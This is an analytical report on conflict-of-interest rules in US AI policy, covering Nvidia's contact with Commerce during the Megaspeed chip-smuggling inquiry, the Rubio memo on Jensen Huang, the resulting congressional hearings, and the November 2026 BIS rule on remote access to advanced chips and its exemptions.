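Administrations of both parties have exchanged staff with the AI industry. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, and Tarun Chhabra, a technology official on Biden's National Security Council, both joined Anthropic after leaving government. Dina Powell McCormick, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, became president of Meta in 2026. Michael Kratsios was a technology official in the first Trump administration, became an executive at the data company Scale AI, and then returned to government as the White House's science director. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, came from Andreessen Horowitz.

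These moves are legal and often useful. Someone who has managed AI engineers is less likely to write a rule that can't work, and a former security official may persuade a company to take spies more seriously. But an official who hopes to join a company has a reason to please it long before any interview, and Section 208 applies only once the official is discussing a job. Friendly relations alone don't trigger it either, so Commerce officials' contacts with Nvidia raise a different question.

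A separate statute permanently bars former officials from representing anyone before the government in a case they worked on that involved particular parties. Senior officials also can't lobby their former agency for a year. But the permanent bar doesn't cover rules for a whole industry, so a junior official who drafts a chip rule could join Nvidia the next week and lobby BIS about that rule. A senior official would have to wait a year, but could meanwhile advise Nvidia's lobbyists behind the scenes.

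Biden's appointees signed a pledge that extended the one-year ban to two years. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. A longer ban would reduce the value of an official's contacts, which was considerable in the study of former Senate aides. It would also make government jobs less attractive to people with good alternatives. Two years still seems reasonable for officials who write rules or approve licences, since their knowledge would remain useful to an employer afterwards.

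### Whether disclosure helps

Many of these disputes end with a demand for disclosure, which takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to sell assets. However, a well-known experiment suggests that disclosure can make advice worse.

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published the experiment in 2005 as *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. They asked volunteers to estimate the value of coins in several jars. The estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance, while advisers could examine it closely before sending a suggestion. Some advisers earned more if the estimator was accurate, while others earned more if the estimator guessed high. The researchers told only some estimators about this conflict of interest.

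Advisers without a conflict of interest suggested about $16 on average, those with an undisclosed conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Estimators discounted the advice after disclosure, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they made larger errors and earned less, while the advisers earned more. Cain and his colleagues thought some advisers exaggerated because they expected estimators to discount their advice, and others because they felt free to mislead people who had been warned.

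Later studies found that the result depends on the situation. Christopher Koch and Carsten Schmidt (2010) found that the harmful effect faded when participants gained experience and advisers had a reputation to protect. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that disclosure reduced people's trust in advice but could increase the pressure to follow it, because rejecting it seemed like an accusation. The pressure fell when the disclosure came from someone else or when people could decide in private. In a 2019 trial at a medical journal, Leslie John and colleagues found that telling peer reviewers about authors' conflicts did not change their ratings.

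Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found that the prospect of disclosure led more advisers to avoid conflicts of interest when they could choose whether to have them. An official who knows that newspapers will publish their shareholdings may likewise sell some of them first.

Officials also differ from the advisers in the coin experiment because people can't discount a regulation as they can a suggestion. Companies and citizens have to live with it even if they learn that its author owned Nvidia shares. Disclosure mainly helps people who can act on it, such as an ethics lawyer who can order a recusal or a legislator who can hold a hearing. This made Sacks's confidential filing a worse problem than the coin experiment might suggest, though publishing it would not have removed the conflict.

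### Waivers or strict rules

The best argument for waivers is that governments need people who understand AI, and many of those people own shares in AI companies. They may be unable to sell those shares quickly, especially if the company is private and restricts transfers. A strict rule could keep these experts out and leave officials dependent on what companies choose to tell them, which is another route to regulatory capture. An engineer with $40,000 of shares in a former employer probably shouldn't have to choose between selling them at a bad price and turning down a year of public service.

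This argument is weaker for the most powerful jobs. Hogarth sold his most relevant holdings and still took the job. In California, Dan Hendrycks gave up his Gray Swan shares although no law required him to. Sacks himself sold assets worth hundreds of millions. Governments can also hear investors' views through public consultations without appointing them as officials.

Strict rules are easier to enforce because an ethics lawyer can confirm that an official sold a stock, but nobody can tell whether a $38 million stake influenced a recommendation. Strict rules also protect honest officials, whose decisions opponents will otherwise blame on their investments. This protection matters for chip exports, where secrecy often prevents the public from judging the decision itself. Enforcement still depends on the Justice Department, which answers to the president, who may have chosen the official.

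Divestment should therefore be the normal rule for anyone who directs AI policy or decides on chip licences, and the tax deferral should be extended to temporary officials so that selling costs them less. Waivers make sense for narrower technical work. They should have a dollar limit as well as a percentage, expire after a fixed time, be published before the work begins, and require an independent body's approval. France's ethics authority can impose binding conditions on former ministers such as Cédric O, though it struggles to enforce them, while the American ethics office can only advise. These rules would not cover the president. Congress would have to pass a separate law requiring presidents to divest, and that law would probably face a constitutional challenge.

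## The Megaspeed inquiry and the leaked memo on Nvidia's chief executive

Section 208 covers an official's financial interests but not contacts with a company. In August 2025 Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, contacted the Commerce Department about its investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and Nvidia customer that investigators suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China. The contact became public in November 2026, soon after newspapers reported that American officials believed Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, was a Chinese spy. She had been in a relationship with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, to whom she is not related. Beijing denies that she worked for its intelligence service, and no charges against her or Megaspeed were public in early December.

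Much of the story comes from officials whom the newspapers didn't name, so the table gives the basis for each event.

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | BIS opens an inquiry into Megaspeed | Official statement |
| May 2025 | BIS asks Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records | Official statement |
| June 2025 | American and Singaporean officers inspect Megaspeed | Official statement |
| June or October 2025 | Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed | Official statement (June); Teter's sworn testimony (October) |
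| August 2025 | Teter contacts Commerce about the case | Unnamed officials |
| After the contact | BIS staff must send requests to Nvidia through their superior | Press report (Bloomberg) |
| Later in 2025 | Commerce pauses its work at the Justice Department's request | Unnamed sources |
| October 2025 | Officials brief Trump on Jensen Huang's relationship | Unnamed sources; Trump denies knowing by May 2026 |
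| Spring 2026 | Marco Rubio's classified memo reaches senior officials | Unnamed sources |
| 8 November 2026 | Jensen Huang acknowledges the relationship | Named source (Huang) |
| 11 and 22 November 2026 | Huang resigns and returns | Undisputed |
| 1–3 December 2026 | Huang and Teter testify | Official transcripts and a Senate hearing |

### The inquiry and the site check

The Department of Justice (2026) gave a short account of the inquiry in a joint statement with the Commerce Department on 17 November 2026. It said BIS opened the inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025, BIS asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check, a visit to see whether a buyer is using controlled goods as promised. They also interviewed Alice Huang, whom the departments described as Megaspeed's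 chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

Nvidia had learned of the authorities' interest earlier. *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Teter told Congress the authorities first asked for records in late 2024.

Megaspeed reportedly bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Chinese companies could often legally rent computing power from data centres abroad, so the purchases don't prove smuggling, even if Megaspeed had Chinese customers. Megaspeed would have been in legal trouble if it had sent the chips on to China without a licence, or if its ultimate parent had its headquarters there.

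Nvidia therefore had an obvious reason to check who owned Megaspeed. Yet according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026), Teter testified that neither Megaspeed's ownership structure nor its lack of revenue raised concerns when Nvidia reviewed it as a prospective customer. A new data-centre company may have no revenue because it has no chips yet, but if it wants to buy chips on this scale, somebody else must be paying, and a seller worried about diversion would want to know who.

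Singapore ran its own investigation. Its government asked the United States for help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance", according to the timeline in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*. Sharpe Research's *Nvidia's top lawyer* (2026) reports that Singapore's home affairs ministry found insufficient evidence of offences over possibly inaccurate declarations and gave Alice Huang a stern warning. The ministry said it had not investigated her for espionage, so its decision has little bearing on the American suspicion that she was a spy.

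### Nvidia's approach to the Commerce Department

The *New York Times* and Bloomberg both reported on Teter's intervention on 9 November 2026, but they described different parts of it.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, summarises the *Times* account. In August 2025 Teter emailed the BIS agents on the case to say that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler. A Commerce official told the *Times* that Kessler told them in reply to keep handling the case strictly according to the rules.

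Bloomberg reported that Teter called Kessler in late summer to find out whether BIS had been involved in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang, according to *Nvidia Intervened in US Government Probe* (Yildirim, 2026). After the call, BIS staff faced restrictions on their work and had to send all requests to Nvidia through Kessler. The Commerce Department had not said who ordered this, according to *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (YAC News, 2026).

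The two accounts are compatible if the call came first and the emails followed. Kessler could also have told the agents to follow the rules and still required them to get his approval for contacts. Such a requirement can have an innocent reason, since an agency doesn't want its agents and leaders to tell a company's lawyers different things. But Kessler was the wrong person to give that approval, because he had reportedly just discussed the case with Nvidia, and BIS also decides Nvidia's export licences.

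Nvidia was a supplier and a likely witness in the case, and its lawyer had legitimate reasons to talk to the investigators. The *Times* acknowledged this in the passage that Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) reproduces. The agents were alarmed that Teter had named their superior. Some thought Kessler's dealings with Nvidia violated procedure and might taint the case.

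The same passage suggests that the headlines about a "halted" inquiry were partly misleading. Commerce's work stopped late in 2025, but the *Times*'s sources said the case went to the Justice Department to protect it from any suspicion of undue influence. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges, which BIS can't do by itself. Nvidia's contact doesn't appear to have ended the investigation, though if it did damage, it was probably by delaying the case and taking it away from the agents who knew it best.

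The departments' joint statement doesn't resolve the dispute. They said they don't usually comment on continuing investigations but wanted to correct "inaccurate information". However, they didn't identify any error or mention Teter, Kessler, the reported restrictions or the pause. They wrote that the Justice Department took the lead "following" the June inspection, which is consistent with a transfer in either July or December. They also said the administration had charged seventeen people in six other chip-smuggling investigations. Those charges are relevant to whether the administration tolerates smuggling in general, but not to how it handled this case.

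In early December, more insiders contradicted the Commerce Department's account. In CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, one source said that Nvidia smuggling cases "died inside Commerce" and that investigators had turned to the FBI. The department says it has enforced its rules aggressively and acted "strictly by the book", the same phrase Kessler reportedly used. Congress could settle much of this by obtaining Kessler's emails to the agents, which should show whether he restricted them and why.

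The *Times* couldn't establish why Teter had made contact, but his testimony on 2 December may explain it. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026), Republican committee chairmen John Moolenaar and Brian Mast say that Nvidia approached the government after Alice Huang asked for information about Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed. If that is right, Nvidia was asking the investigators a question on behalf of someone they had interviewed in the case, which is much worse than a supplier asking for itself. Nvidia told Bloomberg that Teter had not known about Huang's relationship with its chief executive, so he may have thought he was helping an ordinary customer.

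### When Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed

The departments say that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list in June 2025, but Teter testified that he made the decision himself in October. Sharpe Research, which read all 183 pages of his interview, reports that he was "certain" of October and unsure about anything earlier.

The cutoff date affects how Teter's August contact with Commerce looks. If Nvidia cut Megaspeed off in June, Teter was asking about a company that Nvidia no longer supplied. If it waited until October, Megaspeed was still an approved customer at the time and remained one for about four months after American agents inspected it. Teter's date is less flattering to Nvidia, which is some reason to believe him, but the company's records should show which date is right.

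Teter said he acted after a site check in Malaysia at which Nvidia's staff were not allowed to open some crates. He testified that he told Jensen Huang about the block "right away" and that Huang accepted it. But when Huang was asked in the House on 1 December whether anyone had brought the block to his attention, he said, "No, they didn't". He later clarified that he had learned of it "at some point". Two days later he told senators that he had heard of it from Teter, but had learned the reason only after his House interview.

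Sharpe Research notes that Teter never said outright that he had given Huang the reason, and that he twice cited legal privilege. Both men were also recalling a conversation from more than a year earlier. The head of a company as large as Nvidia could easily forget why it had dropped one customer, but that is harder to believe here because Huang told senators that his relationship with Alice Huang lasted from late 2024 until late 2025 or early 2026. But Megaspeed says she left in August 2025, so by October he may not have connected her with the company.

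The testimony also showed that nobody at Nvidia was clearly in charge of following the export rules. Asked who had ultimate responsibility, Huang said, "It would be Tim Teter". Teter called it "a team and companywide effort" and agreed that no single person had been in charge. The problem extends beyond Megaspeed because H200 sales to China require exporter's certificates, which are less reliable if no one at the company is responsible for checking them.

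### The Rubio memo

Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, oversaw a highly classified memo in the spring of 2026. The *Times* revealed his role on 8 November. Political Wire's *Rubio Flagged Nvidia CEO’s Ties to Chinese Spy* (2026) quotes the newspaper's report that the memo warned top officials that Huang "was in a close relationship with a Chinese spy". The memo remains secret, so the public knows only what unnamed people have told reporters about it.

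Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, report that the memo drew on surveillance of Alice Huang and on the Megaspeed investigation, and that it circulated before Trump's trip to China on 13–15 May. Multiple sources told them that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was among its recipients. The Commerce Department did not comment.

Jensen Huang has since confirmed the relationship. American officials believe that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence, but they have not proved it publicly. No public evidence shows that Jensen Huang knew of any such work or gave her secrets, and Trump has said he believes that he didn't know. Nvidia's board said it had no reason to think that anyone had compromised national security secrets, but it said this when announcing its investigation, before the investigators could have found much.

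Rubio may have presented the evidence as stronger than it was, according to a report relayed in Hindustan Times' *Marco Rubio's memo presented CIA report on Jensen Huang in stronger terms* (2026). Intelligence analysts usually state how confident they are in a judgement, and a summary that leaves this out can make a probable link sound certain. News reports have also differed in how much certainty they attribute to officials, describing them as "presuming", "believing" or "concluding" that Alice Huang was a spy. Because the memo and the CIA report are both still secret, outsiders can't tell whether Rubio exaggerated or just wrote more plainly.

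He had a policy reason to make the warning sound urgent. Political Wire's *Rubio Lit the Match On the Jensen Huang Scandal* (2026) quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s report that he had been frustrated for months that Chinese firms were getting advanced Nvidia chips. But he would have had to tell the president about such intelligence whatever he thought of chip exports.

According to the *Times*, Rubio also warned Trump in person on the way to China, before Huang boarded Air Force One at a refuelling stop in Alaska. Asked in November whether he had known at the time, Trump replied, "No, I didn't hear about it then." He also said officials might have shown him the memo but it hadn't made much of an impression. Public Trust Tracker also lists a claim from unnamed sources that officials had briefed Trump on the relationship as early as October 2025. If they did, he knew of it about two months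 before announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200 in China.

On 14 May, during the trip, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s. The approvals look bad for Lutnick if he had already read the memo, but they don't show that he ignored it. Curi and Caputo point out that some H200 approvals dated from February and March, and the department may have decided on the others before the memo arrived. A warning about Huang was a good reason to stop relying on Nvidia's assurances about Chinese buyers, but not a reason to refuse every one of them.

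### Huang's resignation and return

On 8 November Huang acknowledged the relationship, and Nvidia's board said it had confidence in him but opened an independent investigation. By 10 November the company had lost about $1 trillion in market value since the first reports, though part of the fall followed midterm wins by Democrats who had promised to slow the building of data centres. Huang resigned on 11 November, five days before BIS issued a new chip rule.

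The board reinstated Huang eleven days after he resigned. The Information's *Jensen Huang’s Job May Be Even More Difficult Now* calls the reinstatement a manoeuvre that Trump orchestrated. CNA's *Inside the ‘war room’ that lobbied Donald Trump* (2026) describes an organised campaign to persuade the president to bring Huang back, and says his return surprised even Nvidia's most senior executives.

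Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said after Teter's interview that Trump had "personally negotiated" with Huang. Teter had rejected that word in the interview. Sharpe Research found no sign in the transcript or the hearings that Huang promised anything in return for his job. But Teter said he had kept out of the process, so he might not have known about a promise.

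The arrangement is troubling even if Trump and Huang made no bargain. Trump's government licenses Nvidia's exports, and its prosecutors are investigating a former Nvidia customer. Huang now partly owes his job to Trump, who would be embarrassed if the Megaspeed case turned up something against the man he helped restore. An official at BIS or the Justice Department could feel that pressure without being told to do anything.

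The "war room" may also barely appear in lobbying records. American lobbying reports mainly cover contacts about laws, rules, contracts and other government business, so they might not include a request that the president help a private executive get his job back.

### The inquiries in Congress

On 4 November the Republican chairmen of the House committees on China, foreign affairs and intelligence asked Huang to attend a closed briefing. On 12 November the senior Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees began investigating the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. Outlook India (2026) reported that Democrats were also examining whether Nvidia's contacts had influenced the Megaspeed inquiry, while Lutnick's family finances faced separate scrutiny.

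In their published statements, the Republican chairmen have concentrated on Huang and his company, while Democrats have asked more about the administration. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, asked how Nvidia's "influence campaign" had affected decisions on export controls. Democrats can't usually issue subpoenas while they are in the minority, so the questions about Kessler and Lutnick may not get full answers until the party takes control of Congress in January. Lutnick is due to testify on 17 December.

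Huang told the House committees that he did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much revenue they brought in or what checks Nvidia had made on the company, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). The Republican majority counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know". That count is less damning than it sounds, because it comes to about one a page in a transcript of at least 238 pages, and lawyers usually advise witnesses not to guess under oath. It is more telling that Huang, after weeks to prepare, did not know basic facts about one of the most controversial buyers of his chips.

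He did change his position on smuggling. In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but under oath he said he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it.

The committees' summaries need careful reading because they come from politicians who want stricter controls. On 1 December the majority said that Alice Huang had had unmonitored access to Jensen Huang's phone and computer in China at least once. Three days later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) said only that she "could have had access" to his devices. A security investigator would treat these as very different findings. Sharpe Research checked 32 statements that lawmakers had made about Teter's interview against the transcript. It confirmed 12 and judged 14 to be right in part or in substance,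 but not as worded. Three were not in the transcript, and it could not check the other three. It found none flatly false, so the summaries are a fair guide to the topics discussed but not to the exact words.

Evans (2026), in *What Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales*, reports that Teter also described in his interview how a senior Commerce official had asked him to help work out the terms on which Chinese companies could buy advanced chips. Teter sent a draft to prospective buyers and put their edits into a proposal for the government. He also said he knew of no checks Nvidia had made inside China to see where the H200s it had shipped ended up.

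Officials can learn from buyers, who know which security measures are workable in a data centre. Their advice is close to Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying as free help. But the conditions existed to restrain these buyers, and the seller who passed on their edits stood to earn money from each approval. The department could have asked for public comments instead, which would have let American critics of the sales propose edits too.

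### Who gained from the leak

Supporters of tighter export controls benefited most clearly. The Hindustan Times suggested in mid-November that the affair could strengthen efforts in Congress to restrict China's access to Nvidia's chips. When Mast and Moolenaar released Huang's transcript, they called for export control legislation before the end of the year. By then, OpenAI had also resumed its support for such controls.

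The reports described here do not connect OpenAI or AMD with the leak, and benefiting from it would not be evidence of involvement. A crisis at Nvidia was also a risk to OpenAI's plans. AMD, Nvidia's closest American rival, might have gained some customers, but stricter rules on sales to China would have hurt it too.

The leak drew attention to a danger Rubio had warned about, and the *Wall Street Journal* judged that he wasn't among the cabinet members the scandal hurt most. But the leak also revealed that the president had apparently taken Huang to China despite Rubio's warning, which is awkward for a loyal secretary of state.

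Different people may have described the Megaspeed inquiry and the memo to reporters. Investigators who believed their cases were dying had a reason to talk that was unrelated to any company's profits. On the memo, the *Times* cited "multiple people briefed on the matter", so there may have been several leakers with different motives. Their names are not public, and it is unclear whether the government is looking for them. Trump said on 9 November that the FBI was "looking into" a matter involving Huang, but that is not the same as a search for the leakers.

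## The November 2026 chip rule and its exemptions

On 16 November 2026, five days after Huang resigned, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting the chips they can't buy. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any overseas data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. They also need one for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS thinks chips are more likely than usual to end up somewhere else. The rule is a good example of how governments write exemptions, because it combines a compute threshold with one exemption for a type of use and another for companies of one nationality.

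### Why renting was legal

BIS had created the gap itself. It advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Sending a chip across a border required a licence, but a customer in Shanghai could use a chip in Malaysia without one. In guidance of May 2026, BIS confirmed that a company headquartered in China needed a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), but such a company could still rent chips that belonged to someone else.

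BIS's power to regulate the renting directly was doubtful. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes what many see as a gap in BIS's legal powers, which a bill in Congress would fill. The new rule mostly avoids the problem by regulating the chips. An exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data centre that serves these customers.

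The rule appears not to apply when a data centre in Virginia rents chips to a Chinese company, because no chip leaves the United States. An American cloud company might therefore need a licence to serve a Chinese AI laboratory from Malaysia but not from the United States.

### What counts as significant

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), added up across all the chips the data centre makes available to these customers. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so it takes 759 of them to exceed the threshold.

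That is a small amount of computing for a leading developer. Under the European Commission's assumptions about the speed of H100s in practice, 758 of them would take about ten months to perform 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold for models with systemic risk. Reaching California's threshold of 10^26 would take more than eight years. A Chinese laboratory that stayed below the line could therefore train useful models but not compete at the frontier.

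A laboratory might try to get around the threshold by renting 700 chips at each of ten data centres. BIS expected this for training, so the limit also applies to "linked" data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a whole. The limit is easier to avoid for inference, because a company can run separate copies of a model at ten unconnected sites to answer users' questions, with each site below the threshold. This part of the rule therefore looks too weak for BIS's stated aim of limiting the running of advanced models as well as their training.

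Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This is ordinary legal advice, but it shows how data-centre companies may adapt by redesigning their networks, as Nvidia redesigned chips to fit earlier limits.

BIS will review applications that exceed the threshold case by case rather than refuse them automatically, as it has done for the H200 since January. Because BIS does not publish its decisions on individual licences, outsiders may struggle to find out how much computing power Chinese companies can still rent.

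### Who has to check, and by when

Chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories must all perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including into who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter can't escape the rule by avoiding obvious questions. This is relevant to Megaspeed, whose ownership and lack of revenue did not worry Nvidia when it reviewed the company.

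A data centre operator that buys chips for local customers and later rents more than the threshold to a Chinese company also needs a licence for the change of use, even if it had no part in the original export. The rule also covers chips built into foreign products. Export law often exempts foreign goods that contain small amounts of American content, but Morrison Foerster notes that this allowance does not apply here.

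The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, when the Federal Register published it. Some shipments already in transit got a 30-day grace period. Data centres already supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

That last threat is weaker than a fine. A data centre that keeps serving a Chinese customer with chips it already owns may not be exporting or transferring anything, so BIS seems to have chosen a penalty it could impose either way, which is to refuse the operator new chips. That would hurt any company that wants to keep up with its competitors. Morrison Foerster also says that BIS made "significant but contestable" assertions about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal, so an operator that stops by February could still face questions about what it did before.

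### Recommender systems

The first exemption is for "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. A data centre can supply a Chinese company with any amount of computing power for this purpose without needing a licence to serve that company. BIS exempted these systems because, it says, they "do not pose the same national security threat".

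This is plausible, since a program that ranks handbags won't help anyone design a missile, and a ban would have cost data centres a lot of ordinary business. But the exemption depends on what the customer does with the chips. A cloud company can measure how much computing a customer uses, but it's harder to tell what the computing is for, because the same chips can rank handbags or train a language model.

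Some of the companies that could use the exemption for recommendation systems also develop language models. Alibaba, for example, runs large online shops and develops the Qwen models. A data centre could ask Alibaba to promise to use rented chips only for recommendations, but the promise would be hard to check. A limit on how many chips one customer can rent for recommendations would have made the exemption safer.

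### Companies with an American headquarters

The second exemption lets exporters sell to the five countries without a licence if the buyer, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in the United States. In return, exporters have to report the sales. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the reports are monthly.

The rule's summary gives a reason for exempting recommender systems but not for exempting American companies. An obvious reason is that American investigators can demand records more easily from a parent company in Seattle than from one in Kuala Lumpur. The exemption is also worth a lot of money, because an American cloud company can expand in Malaysia as fast as it can get chips, while a local competitor has to apply for a licence and wait.

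The new rule also disadvantages companies from allied countries. The AI Diffusion Rule had exemptions for firms from 18 close allies, but the new rule has no equivalent for a Japanese or German company that wants to build in Malaysia. If the purpose is to keep chips with owners that a friendly government can investigate, it's hard to see why Japan doesn't qualify.

Stigler predicted that industries would prefer favours they don't have to share with competitors, and this exemption fits that description. But officials worried about diversion through little-known local firms could have arrived at the same wording without any lobbying by the American companies.

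The commerce secretary can add countries to the list after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Marco Rubio holds both posts, so for now Lutnick would have to consult him.

### Three buyers

The two licence requirements are separate. One depends on where the chips go, and the other on whom the data centre serves.

| Buyer | Licence because of the country? | Licence because of the customer? |
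|---|---|---|
| American cloud company buying 10,000 H200s for Malaysia, with no large Chinese customers | No, if the exporter files its reports | No |
| Singaporean data centre buying 2,000 H100s to rent to a Chinese AI laboratory | Yes | Yes |
| Singaporean data centre buying 2,000 H100s to run a Chinese online retailer's recommendations | Yes | No |

The American company's nationality exempts it from the licence requirement for Malaysia but not from the one for large Chinese customers. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so the company needs a licence if it rents 759 of its 10,000 chips to a Chinese laboratory.

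The rule mainly targets the second buyer. Its 2,000 chips have a combined TPP of 31.6 million, more than two and a half times the threshold. Even if it rented the laboratory only 758 of them and found other customers for the rest, it would still need a licence to bring the chips into Singapore. If the chips had been in its building before 19 November, only the requirement about customers would apply, and it would have until February to get a licence.

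The third buyer's case shows that the recommender exemption does not remove the need for a licence to send chips to the five countries. A data centre in Japan could serve the same retailer without a licence. If the retailer then used more than 758 of the chips to train a chatbot, the exemption would no longer apply.

The rule and its exemptions favour American cloud companies, Chinese retailers and social media companies, and data centres in countries not on the list. They hurt Chinese AI laboratories and local data-centre companies in the five countries. Nvidia could sell fewer chips to data centres that serve those laboratories, though American buyers may take many of the chips instead. Huawei might gain a little if Chinese laboratories that can't rent Nvidia's chips use more of Huawei's.

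The rule also hurts some chip designers. A factory that makes advanced chips must presume they are restricted data-centre chips unless it can show that they aren't. The rule removes some of the ways to show this when the designer is in a country subject to a licence requirement. BIS wants more control over companies that design chips in one country and have them made in another.

### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

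The same document formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department had promised in May 2025 not to enforce. The repeal removed the worldwide licence requirement and the national quotas, so exporters to Poland or Switzerland no longer depend on that promise. Older licence requirements return for China, the Gulf states and other places that BIS had restricted before 2025.

The repeal also removes the controls on exporting the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. These controls were the only part of American export law that used a training-compute threshold, and they were never enforced.

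BIS kept the part of the old rule that expanded its control over advanced chips made abroad with American technology to cover every destination. Without that part, the new rule would have much less effect, because Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan.

The thresholds in the two rules have different purposes. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts the old national quota at 790 million TPP, which is 66 times the new threshold. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025) puts the old yearly limit for small orders at 26.9 million TPP per buyer, which is more than twice the new threshold, but that limit never applied to Chinese companies. The new rule is therefore looser for most of the world and stricter for anyone with Chinese customers.

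### Effect first, comments afterwards

Federal agencies normally publish a draft, collect comments and then issue a final rule. An interim final rule takes effect before the agency collects comments. The public can comment on this one until 19 January 2027.

*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip advance notice, and that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies. It is fairly routine for chip controls, however, and BIS also used it in October 2022 and January 2026. In 2022, BIS cited the risk of stockpiling. That concern is reasonable here too, since data centre operators could have signed long contracts during a consultation.

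Late comments can still lead to changes. Comments on the 2022 rule helped persuade BIS to drop the interconnect test a year later. But existing data centres must get their licences within a month of the end of the comment period, probably before BIS has responded to any comments.

Some companies may also have had an earlier chance to comment. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported in August that Commerce might show a draft to trade groups starting in September. If it did, those groups could influence the wording before the rule took effect, while everyone else could comment only afterward.

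### The rule's unusual authors

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's staff for security policy. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Other departments usually review chip rules, but the issuing agency doesn't normally announce that somebody else wrote the rule.

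The statement followed a public quarrel between the Treasury and Commerce departments. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the week before that Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. On the day the rule came out, Trump acknowledged the tension, suggested that Lutnick might have delayed the restrictions to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, and said he understood both sides.

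BIS may have wanted to distance itself from a rule it disliked, or the White House may have wanted to show that officials under scrutiny for their contacts with Nvidia had not written it. Neither explanation is confirmed. The statement is also hard to reconcile with earlier reports that Commerce was preparing the rule. Perhaps Commerce wrote an early version and the other two replaced it.

BIS still administers the rule, whoever wrote it, and will receive the comments, review the licence applications and decide how strictly to treat each one. If the Treasury took over the drafting because it didn't trust Commerce to be firm with Nvidia and its customers, it left Commerce with the decisions that outsiders will find hardest to see.

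### Whether the leak produced the rule

*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule "the first policy response to the scandal" over Huang. The timing suggests this, since BIS released the rule eight days after the *Times* revealed Rubio's role in the memo. The rule also closely fits the case of Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore that rented chips in Malaysia to Chinese customers.

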